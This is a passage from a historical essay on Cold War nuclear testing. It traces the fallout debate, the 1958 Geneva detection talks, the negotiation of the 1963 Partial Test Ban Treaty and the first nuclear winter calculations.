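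The majority adopted a softer paragraph, which said that all steps to reduce people's exposure, including avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure and ending contamination from nuclear explosions, "will act to the benefit of human health". It added that decisions about controlling these sources lay outside the committee's work. The text came from a Belgian draft that the State Department considered the best it could get, so governments as well as scientists shaped the wording. A country could follow the paragraph's recommendation and keep testing if it found a way to test without contaminating the environment.

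Sweden's delegate told the First Committee in December that the members had been unanimous on the science and had differed mainly over their own committee's terms of reference. The vote on the Soviet proposal partly supports him. Japan, whose fishermen were the best-known victims of fallout, voted against it, and India, which had been calling for a halt to tests since 1954, abstained, though neither is likely to have thought fallout harmless. Zorin himself said the majority had reached the same conclusion as the Soviet draft but had stated it less forthrightly. But the dispute over the terms of reference was also about policy, since a government that wanted to keep testing had an obvious reason to prefer a committee that gave no advice on it.

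The vote on an Indian proposal is harder to interpret. India wanted the committee to state that nuclear tests were currently the main cause of the rise in worldwide contamination, a factual claim with no recommendation. The proposal failed with five votes in favor, five against and five abstentions. The United States, France, Japan and Brazil voted for it with India. Britain, Australia, Sweden, Mexico and Argentina voted against it, and the Soviet Union, its two supporters, Belgium and Canada abstained. The vote did not divide East from West. The N.Z. Press Association account does not give the members' reasons. The Soviet side may have been unwilling to endorse a weaker text than its own, and some of the others may have disliked singling out tests when medical X-rays gave people larger doses.

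The American mission had expected even the softer paragraph to cause trouble. In a telegram, it predicted that people would read the paragraph as a call to stop testing, and that a United Nations report would get far more attention than the Academy's had, although few of the facts were new. The mission also doubted that Washington could persuade the world to accept some radiation for the sake of Western defense, since the obvious reply was that it was better to err on the side of safety. It advised the government to announce any move toward suspending tests before the report came out. American officials thus took the finding seriously as a political problem, but this does not mean they had changed their minds about the danger.

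By December both governments had praised the report in front of each other and backed a resolution to keep the committee going. That meets the definition of shared evidence for the claim that fallout did some harm, but not for how much. The Swedish delegate reported that new experiments had again raised doubts about whether even the assumption of proportionality held for mutations at very small doses. Accepting the report also did not make either side candid about its own tests. Zorin blamed American explosions in the Pacific for contaminating Asia and warned about French plans to test in the Sahara, but the United Nations record of his speech contains nothing about fallout from Soviet tests, which had resumed that autumn.

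### The Pugwash meetings

Soviet and Western scientists had also begun to meet privately. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, urging scientists to discuss the dangers of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the war, helped organize the meeting. After Castle Bravo he had used samples from the *Lucky Dragon* to work out how the bomb was built, and calculated that it produced a thousand times as much fallout as an ordinary atomic bomb.

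People at Pugwash spoke for themselves, so they could explore ideas without waiting for instructions but could not commit their governments to anything. Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009) credits groups such as Pugwash with using quiet, unofficial contacts to develop the proposals that made a workable treaty possible. It gives no example, and the two 1958 reports came from official bodies. The safest claim is that the early meetings gave some scientists from the two blocs practice in discussing nuclear weapons with each other.

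### How to catch a secret test

UNSCEAR gave governments a reason to want a test ban but no way to tell whether a rival was keeping to it. In January 1958 the US National Security Council asked for a study of that problem. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, monitoring the Soviet Union and China would take about 70 stations on their territory, some flights over it, and immediate access to suspicious sites. The Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA each contributed an appendix, and the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe wrote one on how a country might conceal underground tests. The group could not agree on whether a halt to testing would help or hurt the United States militarily.

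President Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Khrushchev then agreed to have experts from both sides study how to detect nuclear tests. The experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that tests would end if the conference succeeded. The Western team insisted on discussing only technical questions, and after a day's pause the Soviets gave in.

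In 1958, Soviet and Western experts agreed on four methods of detecting nuclear tests. The best account of the bargaining is *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, wrote for other American officials. It gives only the Western view, but he was not writing for the public and had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

| Method | What it could detect | What might look the same |
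|---|---|---|
| Sound waves in air and water | One-kiloton explosions in the air up to a height of 30 km, perhaps 50; small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors, volcanoes, undersea disturbances |
| Radioactive debris | One-kiloton explosions up to 10 km high, from samples taken on the ground 5 to 20 days later | Debris from earlier tests |
| Seismic waves | At least 90% of five-kiloton explosions underground | Earthquakes |
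| Radio pulse | Explosions on or above the ground, at long range | Lightning, beyond about 1,000 km |

Aircraft could collect debris sooner, within two to five days, and so establish the time and place of an explosion more accurately. Debris was the best proof of a test in the air, since nothing in nature produces it. The radioactive material that made a test harmful to other countries also made it detectable. An explosion deep underground leaves its debris in the rock, where it harms few people and inspectors can reach it only by drilling.

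To detect underground tests, the experts had to rely on seismic waves. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. A clear pull at any station therefore proves that the event was an earthquake, but recording only pushes doesn't prove that it was an explosion, because the stations that would have recorded a pull may have been too far away. The experts decided that at least five stations had to record the first movement clearly, and this largely determined how many stations the system needed.

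Throughout the conference the Soviets argued that detection was easy, while the Western scientists argued that it was hard. These were convenient positions, since easy detection would mean fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. But when the Soviets presented theoretical ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The data persuaded the Soviets, who accepted the Western text with small changes. They resisted the use of aircraft for several weeks, apparently while waiting for instructions from Moscow, and then agreed even to occasional flights over a country's territory in that country's own planes, with foreign observers on board.

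The Western side had its failures too. An American scientist cited an explosion whose radio pulse had been blocked, then admitted under questioning that it had taken place under 75 feet of earth. The Soviets found this very funny and never fully accepted that a country could hide the pulse. The two sides also spent most of a Saturday arguing about how to detect explosions at very high altitude. The Western team gave way on Monday, which disappointed the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, whose delegation had spent Sunday preparing a rebuttal.

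The number of stations was the hardest question. Western scientists calculated that identifying explosions as small as one kiloton anywhere in the world would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for explosions of five kilotons. This would take 160 to 170 stations by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet ones, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 of the stations, each with about 30 or more staff. Even with this network, 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more would be impossible to tell from a nuclear test, and the Soviets agreed that inspectors should visit the sites of these events.

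Many American delegates arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak detection system so that it could test in secret. Scoville writes that every Western delegate he asked had changed his mind by the end. The Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would have had little reason to want. He predicted that they would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught breaking it, and in September 1961 they resumed testing openly. The conference thus gave each side evidence about seismology and about the other's intentions, which UNSCEAR's work on doses could hardly have revealed.

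The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and to negotiate a permanent ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, conclude that the Geneva report was positive enough to make this decision easier. UNSCEAR's report had come out only 12 days earlier, so the timing alone does not show which mattered more. Public fear of fallout had helped create the pressure for a halt, and the experts gave Eisenhower an answer to officials who said nobody could police one. All three countries hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on October 31.

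### How the seismic agreement came apart

The experts had left two political questions open: who would staff the control posts and who would decide when an inspection was necessary. The Soviet Union wanted its own citizens to run most of the posts on its territory and wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections. Burr and Montford report that Eisenhower's government saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society as well as a way to detect tests, and that opening was what worried the Soviets.

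The technical agreement did not last long either. Much of what the experts knew about the seismic signals of underground explosions came from one American test, Rainier, in September 1957. The Rainier data had persuaded the Soviets that telling explosions from earthquakes was difficult. In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests in Nevada, and in January 1959 it told the Soviets that the new data made the problem look considerably worse than the experts had thought. By this assessment, the same network would leave many more unexplained events and so require more inspections. According to Burr and Montford, the assessment turned out to be wrong.

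In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, proposed a way to hide an underground test. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and presses on them too gently to break the rock, so much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. In theory the signal might shrink several hundredfold. Even if it shrank only tenfold, a 50-kiloton test would look like a 5-kiloton one, which was at the limit of the Geneva system.

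The American study of early 1958 had already warned that an explosion surrounded by compressible material might send out a much weaker signal than Rainier. The physics proved sound in 1966, when the United States exploded a small device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been. It was less clear that anyone would cheat this way, because a cavity for even a few kilotons has to be tens of meters across and deep underground, and a country would have to dig it without anyone noticing.

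From the Soviet point of view, the Americans had persuaded them with one test, signed a report based on it, and then returned within months with secret data that implied a need for more foreign inspectors. The Soviets had no comparable underground tests with which to check the claim, so they could not easily tell an honest scientific correction from a negotiating trick. The lack of independent confirmation did more damage here than in UNSCEAR, whose members had agreed that fallout was harmful but had left a very wide range for how much, so new data could change the estimate without breaking the agreement. The Geneva experts had agreed on a specific explosion size and number of posts, which negotiators needed in order to write a treaty but which new data could easily overturn.

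Disagreement grew in late 1959, when the United States and Britain tried to reopen the question of seismic detection. The following spring the negotiators found a way around it. They would ban all tests in the air, in space and under water, along with the larger underground ones, and put a temporary moratorium on underground tests too small to identify. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May 1960. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared.

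## Why the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963

Before the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960, the West had offered a simpler treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere but allow them underground. The idea came from AEC chairman John McCone, who wanted to continue testing. He proposed it to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in January 1959. Burr and Montford report that Dulles rejected it because the Soviet Union could then break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. Eisenhower made the offer that April anyway. The West renewed it in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev refused each time before accepting in July 1963.

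Scientists' estimates of the harm from fallout changed little between 1959 and 1963. Fallout may explain why so many people wanted a treaty, but it can't explain on its own why Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban in 1963 after refusing one in 1959.

### The halt of 1958

Eisenhower's reasons for halting tests had more to do with his country's reputation than with strontium-90. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954, two months after Castle Bravo. In April 1958 Dulles asked a group of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. When Strauss complained that August about the decision to stop testing, Eisenhower replied that the AEC's policy offered nothing except an endless arms race.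 Fallout contributed to these concerns because it had done much to damage the country's reputation, but in Burr and Montford's summaries of these conversations, nobody discusses how many people the tests might kill.

In March 1958 State Department analysts wrote that Soviet leaders probably saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from building the bomb while giving up fairly little themselves. The analysts thought a ban would also help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

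The Soviet halt that began that month lasted only half a year. The United States and Britain kept testing, and Khrushchev ordered his laboratories to prepare to resume. Sakharov listed alternatives, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces from his memoirs. He wanted the Soviet Union to wait at least a year, since the Americans and British had said that a year was all they needed. Meanwhile, designers could change the devices scheduled for testing so that the military could deploy them untested. In the long run, computers and laboratory experiments could replace explosions. Khrushchev went ahead, and Soviet tests resumed on September 30.

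A rush of tests before the talks opened raised the totals for 1958. Hamblin, in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, gives 72 American tests that year, 34 Soviet and five British. The US Department of Energy's official list has 77 American tests, up from 32 in 1957, and Russia's official list also has 34 Soviet tests. Testing then stopped for almost three years, apart from a few tests by France, which was not in the talks. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes this moratorium as a success that ended in failure.

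### Twenty inspections or three

After the Paris summit failed, the negotiators argued mainly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

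The two sides came closer than these figures suggest, because President Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiators to settle for five inspections. The Soviet diplomats would not go above two or three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, since the two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

Part of the Western demand for inspections rested on the American assessment of January 1959, in which a US Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, used the office's data to tell him that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 events a year to have any real chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Soviet scientists had correctly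 challenged the earthquake figures, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. By the time new research corrected it in 1962, Soviet negotiators could argue that inspections were unnecessary, but American officials still wanted them to deter cheating.

Khrushchev objected to inspections because he feared spying, so his objection did not depend on seismology. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that Western scientists who called for inspections were helping to "introduce spies into USSR". A few months earlier, his security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed the West important information about Soviet forces. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is the difficulty with inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Western governments feared that a treaty without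 strict controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), a history based on interviews with diplomats.

### The tests of 1961 and 1962

In the summer of 1961 the American and Soviet militaries were pressing for new nuclear tests, and a crisis over West Berlin was getting worse. An American panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent need to resume testing. Kennedy expected to resume fairly soon but worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

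Khrushchev moved first, telling his weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting on July 10 that tests would start again. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, on the biographical website sakharov.space, describes a note that Sakharov handed him. Sakharov argued in it that new tests would give the United States a chance to improve its own weapons and might do irreparable harm to the talks. Khrushchev answered him over dinner for at least half an hour, saying that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

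The Soviet Union set off the first bomb of its resumed tests on September 1, and American instruments picked up the sound waves almost immediately. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own equipment. This would have settled the dispute over inspectors, but Khrushchev refused. According to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he insisted on a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, and said that his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart". He also called the offer dishonest, because the Americans were ready to test underground and could keep improving their weapons that way. He had a point, since the United States had tested underground many times and the Soviet Union had never done so.

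Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin within two weeks. "They had spit in our eye three times," he explained to his ambassador at the United Nations. The first Soviet explosion was over 100 kilotons, and Kennedy wanted the first American one to be bigger, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Sakharov, who directed the design, had halved its yield to reduce the harm to people and the environment. The State Department had told its diplomats to condemn the test in advance as irresponsible and to focus on its enormous yield, so that the United States could still hold atmospheric tests of its own. Glenn Seaborg, the new AEC chairman, advised Kennedy to approve such tests while the Soviet series was still going on, when the protests would be milder. Kennedy waited until April 1962. He then worried that someone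 would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, so he asked for the test there to come at the end of the series. The planners did intend to reduce fallout by limiting the tests' fission yield.

Hamblin calls the tests of 1961 and 1962 a "last hurrah". According to the official lists, the Soviet Union held 59 tests in 1961 and 79 in 1962, and the United States held 10 and 96. Hamblin overstates the size of Operation Dominic, the American series in the Pacific, at more than a hundred tests. The Department of Energy counts 36, and most of the other American tests in 1962 took place underground in Nevada. Even so, UNSCEAR's later figures imply that the atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962 produced more than half the total yield of all atmospheric tests ever held.

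### Sakharov and Adamsky

In September 1962 Sakharov lost another argument, this time over whether to test two nearly identical warheads designed by competing Soviet laboratories. He thought it criminal to contaminate the atmosphere by testing both. sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist* relates that officials secretly moved up the date of the second test so that he could not interfere. Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept, and decided to devote himself to ending tests that harmed living things.

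Sakharov's colleague Viktor Adamsky, who had helped him design the 50-megaton bomb, favored a ban that left out underground tests. His article *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, published under the spelling Adamskii, describes how physicists at their laboratory, worried about the medical dangers of fallout, tried to win Soviet policymakers over to this idea. Adamsky set out the case in a memorandum for Khrushchev, and Sakharov took the proposal to Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons.

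Some accounts give the two men much of the credit for the treaty. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* says that Sakharov "finally succeeded in convincing" the Soviet leaders, and sakharov.space says that the breakthrough was possible only after Sakharov had persuaded Khrushchev. Neither cites a Soviet record of the decision, and nobody has established that Khrushchev read the memorandum. The idea was not new to him. Western leaders had proposed it repeatedly, and in November 1961 his own government had suggested a similar ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests.

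The scientists may have influenced Khrushchev in a more limited way. In 1961 he had complained that an atmospheric ban would favor the country that knew how to test underground. Soviet scientists then learned to do so, with one underground test that October and another in February 1962. Leading weapons designers recommended a ban of this kind out of concern about fallout, but they were also telling the government that their work could continue under it. That may have reassured Khrushchev by reducing what the Soviet Union would have to give up under the treaty.

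### How Khrushchev came to accept

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides keener on an agreement, but their next attempt failed. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and the interpreter backed him up. The talks broke down when the Americans asked for eight to ten. Until late spring, Khrushchev kept rejecting a ban that left out underground tests.

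Accounts differ on how the Cuban missile crisis affected Khrushchev. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis, compares his conduct in each year from 1955 to 1963 and concludes that the crisis changed his beliefs about dealing with the United States. An article in The New York Review of Books argues instead that the problems that had led him to put missiles in Cuba remained after the crisis and forced him to back down on the test ban, as he had over the missiles. He kept refusing for months after the crisis, which fits the second account somewhat better, though people can also take months to act on a change of mind.

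The mood improved in June. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had been exchanging secret letters, and the American editor Norman Cousins had been carrying messages between Washington and Moscow. On June 10, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington calling for better relations and promising that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban needing no inspections, which would cover tests in the air, in space and under water.

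The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British minister Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in Moscow on July 15. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, drawing on Harriman's telegram, reports that Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The envoys recorded their preference for a ban on all tests, then settled for the partial ban Khrushchev wanted. Time's *Cold War the Spirit of Moscow* reports that a chair crashed to the floor during an argument about seismic detection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, remarked that everyone had detected it, and Hailsham replied, "It still needs inspection." The negotiators initialed the treaty on July 25.

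Harriman thought that Khrushchev mainly wanted to use the treaty against China. The Soviet Union and China were quarreling openly, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month. China was preparing its first nuclear test and would not sign. Harriman expected Khrushchev to collect as many signatures as he could, so that China would stand almost alone on what he called a "highly emotional subject". At a reception, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when China exploded its bomb.

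On July 30, the CIA gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, its own list of Soviet motives. According to Burr and Montford's summary, the motives were to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, isolate China and relax tensions in Europe so that the Soviet government could cut military spending. Fallout is not on the list, but the plan to isolate China relied on it, because a Chinese test would outrage other countries only if their people already cared about fallout. Khrushchev also told the envoys that a ban of this form satisfied world opinion.

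Kennedy worried about China too, and about the spread of the bomb in general. In March 1963 he told reporters that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His officials had discussed attacking the Chinese program, possibly together with the Soviet Union, and he told Harriman to sound Khrushchev out. Khrushchev showed no interest. His own worry was that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, either its own or those of a fleet that NATO countries would operate jointly.

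The treaty was poorly suited to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country could still develop a bomb by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers saw this but "believed it was worth a try". In a February 1963 study, US officials had doubted that even a ban on all tests would be much of an obstacle to the spread, although they thought it might make other measures easier.

The United States also had a lead to protect. In 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that a ban on all tests would probably favor the United States, since it was ahead in small, efficient weapons and a ban would slow both countries down. An atmospheric ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying that the Soviet Union was cheating. The Joint Chiefs, however, believed the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. Each country could therefore think it was protecting its own lead,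 which may have made an agreement easier to reach.

### How Kennedy presented the treaty

Kennedy explained the treaty to Americans on radio and television on July 26. He presented it as a step toward reducing tension between the powers, freeing the world from fallout, halting the spread of nuclear weapons and slowing the arms race. He accepted reasoning about fallout that officials had spent years playing down. The number of children with bone cancer or leukemia from the tests might seem small compared with natural hazards, he said, but this was "not a statistical issue", and the loss of even one life should concern everyone. Sakharov had written much the same in 1958. Kennedy applied this reasoning to a policy he had already chosen. He also said that America's tests the year before had kept fallout to a minimum.

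Khrushchev emphasized peace. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War* reports that on the same day he called the treaty "an event of great international importance" but warned that it would not end the arms race.

The treaty addresses fallout twice. The preamble only expresses a wish to end contamination, but the first article forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it.

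In the Senate, whose approval Kennedy needed, most of the argument was about military risk. Edward Teller and some Republicans attacked the treaty. The negotiators had already made sure that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty endangered its supreme interests, because senators would not have accepted it otherwise. The Joint Chiefs could have sunk it by testifying against it. They agreed to support it on four conditions:

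- an aggressive program of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better means of monitoring other countries

In September 1963 Kennedy assured Senate leaders in a letter that underground testing would go forward vigorously. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on September 24. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion over the following 30 years.

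Concern about fallout helped win over the public, and years of campaigning against tests had prepared people to welcome a ban. But the Joint Chiefs wanted guarantees that the nuclear weapons program would continue, and Kennedy provided those guarantees.

### Testing after the treaty

Underground tests quickly replaced atmospheric ones. These totals combine the official American and Russian lists with the British record. Britain carried out all its underground tests jointly with the United States in Nevada, and the American row excludes them.

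| Country | In the air, in space or under water | Underground, to the end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 22 |

All the tests in the second column came before the treaty. The United States averaged 46 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1969, about twice its rate for all kinds of tests from 1951 to 1958. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that underground testing went on "intensively" until the two countries began discussing limits on the tests' yield.

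Fallout still fell sharply. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average person's yearly dose from tests peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and had dropped to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China did not sign the treaty. France continued atmospheric tests in the Pacific until 1974, and China held its first test in October 1964 and 22 more atmospheric ones by 1980. Their tests added far less fallout than the American and Soviet tests had.

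The treaty banned the tests that were easiest to detect from abroad, which also caused nearly all the fallout. Verification alone does not explain its terms, because seismographs could also identify large underground explosions. In February 1960 the United States had proposed banning every underground test above about 20 kilotons. If the negotiators had banned whatever they could monitor, they would have kept that limit. Instead they left underground tests of any size legal, including ones much bigger than the Hiroshima bomb.

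The 1963 treaty allowed only underground tests, a boundary that matches the spread of fallout better than the limits of detection. Military interests favored the same boundary, however, since American and Soviet laboratories wanted to test large weapons underground. Allowing these tests also spared the negotiators another argument about how to estimate an explosion's size from seismic readings.

### Harm or embarrassment

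Historians disagree about whether governments responded to the evidence of harm or only to the public outcry. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout*, a history that draws on English, Russian and Japanese sources, that the treaty began as an arms-control measure and became a measure against pollution as well. In his account, a worldwide debate about risk turned fallout from a tolerable side effect of national defense into an unacceptable hazard. Surveys by local scientists and citizens in places such as Minnesota and Wales found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials then had to admit how little science supported their assurances, and people lost trust in them. At about the same time, opponents of arms control developed underground testing as a way to contain fallout without stopping the tests. Higuchi thinks that the loss of trust and the option of testing underground together led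 Britain and the United States to seek an atmospheric ban. The Wilson Center's introduction to a talk by Higuchi, also titled *Political Fallout*, describes the treaty as one of the first international agreements on a global environmental problem.

Hamblin argues that governments responded to the political trouble that fallout caused and never properly considered the evidence of harm. By signing the treaty as a gesture of peace, they avoided deciding whether the harm alone was a reason to stop testing. Hamblin's main evidence is that the powers' tests in 1962 released large amounts of radioactive debris into the air while diplomats were already working toward a ban.

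The burst of tests is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each country keeps testing as long as the harm to itself is smaller than the military gain, even if it counts the harm honestly. A coming ban also makes the last permitted tests more valuable. The burst therefore shows that both governments put military advantage above the harm, but not that they thought the harm was imaginary. Private remarks by American officials support Hamblin better, since they were about allies, the United Nations and photographs of mushroom clouds, and seldom about victims.

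Higuchi replies, in effect, that some leaders and scientific advisers still objected to fallout on moral grounds in 1961 and 1962. Sakharov's decision to halve the yield of the largest bomb is a clear example, and the American limit on fission yields may be another. But Sakharov did not make policy, and the Americans also had to consider protests.

Governments' handling of the rule about debris crossing borders also supports Hamblin's view. In January 1965 a Soviet underground explosion, meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan, sent radioactive debris as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation but did not press the matter. A government that had signed mainly to stop contamination would probably have pressed harder. But Higuchi points out that no country that has since declared itself a nuclear power has tested in the atmosphere. A lasting taboo on fallout is probably part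 of the explanation, though these countries also had another reason to test underground, since foreign laboratories can learn about a bomb's design from debris in the air.

Both historians think that public alarm mattered, and the alarm came largely from what scientists had found. The evidence could therefore affect the treaty even if it moved few leaders directly. Agreement between the two governments about the evidence seems to have contributed less. Both had accepted evidence since 1958 that fallout did some harm. Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's popular article on the subject, but only for a magazine meant for foreigners, which Soviet readers could not get. In 1961 this shared evidence did not prevent the heaviest testing in history.

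The treaty's timing owes more to the Soviet quarrel with China, the Cuban missile crisis and the failure to agree on inspections than to fallout. The Soviet Union had also learned to test underground. But these causes do not explain why a ban on atmospheric tests alone was worth signing. Such a ban did not stop the arms race, and it left new nuclear powers free to test underground. Its value to Kennedy and Khrushchev came largely from the relief people around the world would feel when the fallout stopped. Without that relief, China would have lost very little by refusing to sign.

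## How scientists calculated nuclear winter, 1982–1983

The 1963 treaty put no limit on how many weapons a country could build. Twenty years later the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 between them. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, put their total yield at nearly 15,000 megatons, more than 30 times that of all the atmospheric tests. Its author was Carl Sagan, an American astronomer who also wrote the TTAPS study with four colleagues.

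Nuclear tests had not noticeably changed the climate. Sagan argued that this was because they were spread over many years and took place over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where they started no fires. In a war, thousands of explosions would come almost at once, many of them over cities. Smoke is the main cause of nuclear winter, so scientists first had to estimate what would burn.

### From dust on Mars to smoke on Earth

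In the early 1970s, an American Mariner spacecraft recorded widespread dust storms on Mars. The dust absorbed so much sunlight that the upper air became much warmer than normal and the ground much colder, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon then applied what they had learned to volcanoes. In a 1983 article for *Parade* magazine, Sagan wrote that the cooling they calculated for major eruptions, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This agreement was some reason to trust the method, although a nuclear war might block far more sunlight than any eruption they could check it against.

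In 1981 the group turned to nuclear war, together with Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years. At first they considered only dust, which would probably have produced modest cooling. *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees* (Levi and Rothman, 1985) compares the dust from a large nuclear war with that from the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. New England had snow the following June, but the northern hemisphere's average temperature fell by only about 1 °C.

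Scientists' estimates of how nuclear war would affect the climate changed when they included smoke. A few American reports of the 1960s had mentioned that smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate, and in 1950 smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had cooled Washington, D.C., by several degrees. But nobody calculated the effect until 1982, when Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, published a paper in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They estimated that if a war burned a million square kilometers of forest, an area about the size of Egypt, the smoke would block at least half of the noon sunlight reaching the ground and possibly more than 99% (quoted on AZ Quotes). They also suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke than forests.

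Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that Crutzen and Birks did not calculate how the darkness would affect temperatures. The TTAPS group did, by adding smoke to the calculation they had begun for dust. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. Almost 100 scientists discussed the findings at a conference in Massachusetts in April 1983. The group announced them in Washington at the end of October, nearly two months before *Science* published the paper, so the public heard the conclusions before most scientists could examine the calculation.

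### From warheads to smoke

The TTAPS group considered several dozen possible wars. Their base case was a war of about 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons, with 1,000 megatons used on cities and industry and 4,000 on military targets. Somewhat more than half of the yield was exploded at ground level, mostly to destroy missile silos, and lifted 960 million tons of dust. The rest was exploded in the air, which raises little dust but starts fires over a wide area.

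The amount of smoke from a fire is a product of four quantities:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes fine smoke × share of the smoke that rain does not remove at once

Levi and Rothman reconstructed the values that TTAPS used in the base case.

| | Forests | City centers | Rest of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
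| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share left after early rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (million tons) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

The city centers burn completely in this scenario because TTAPS assumed firestorms there. A firestorm is a mass fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. It leaves little fuel unburned, but it can also form a rain cloud that washes out some of the soot, as happened at Hiroshima. The three columns add up to 210 million tons of smoke, and smoldering fires brought the TTAPS total to about 225 million. A fifth of the megatons hit cities and industry, which produced about 60% of the smoke.

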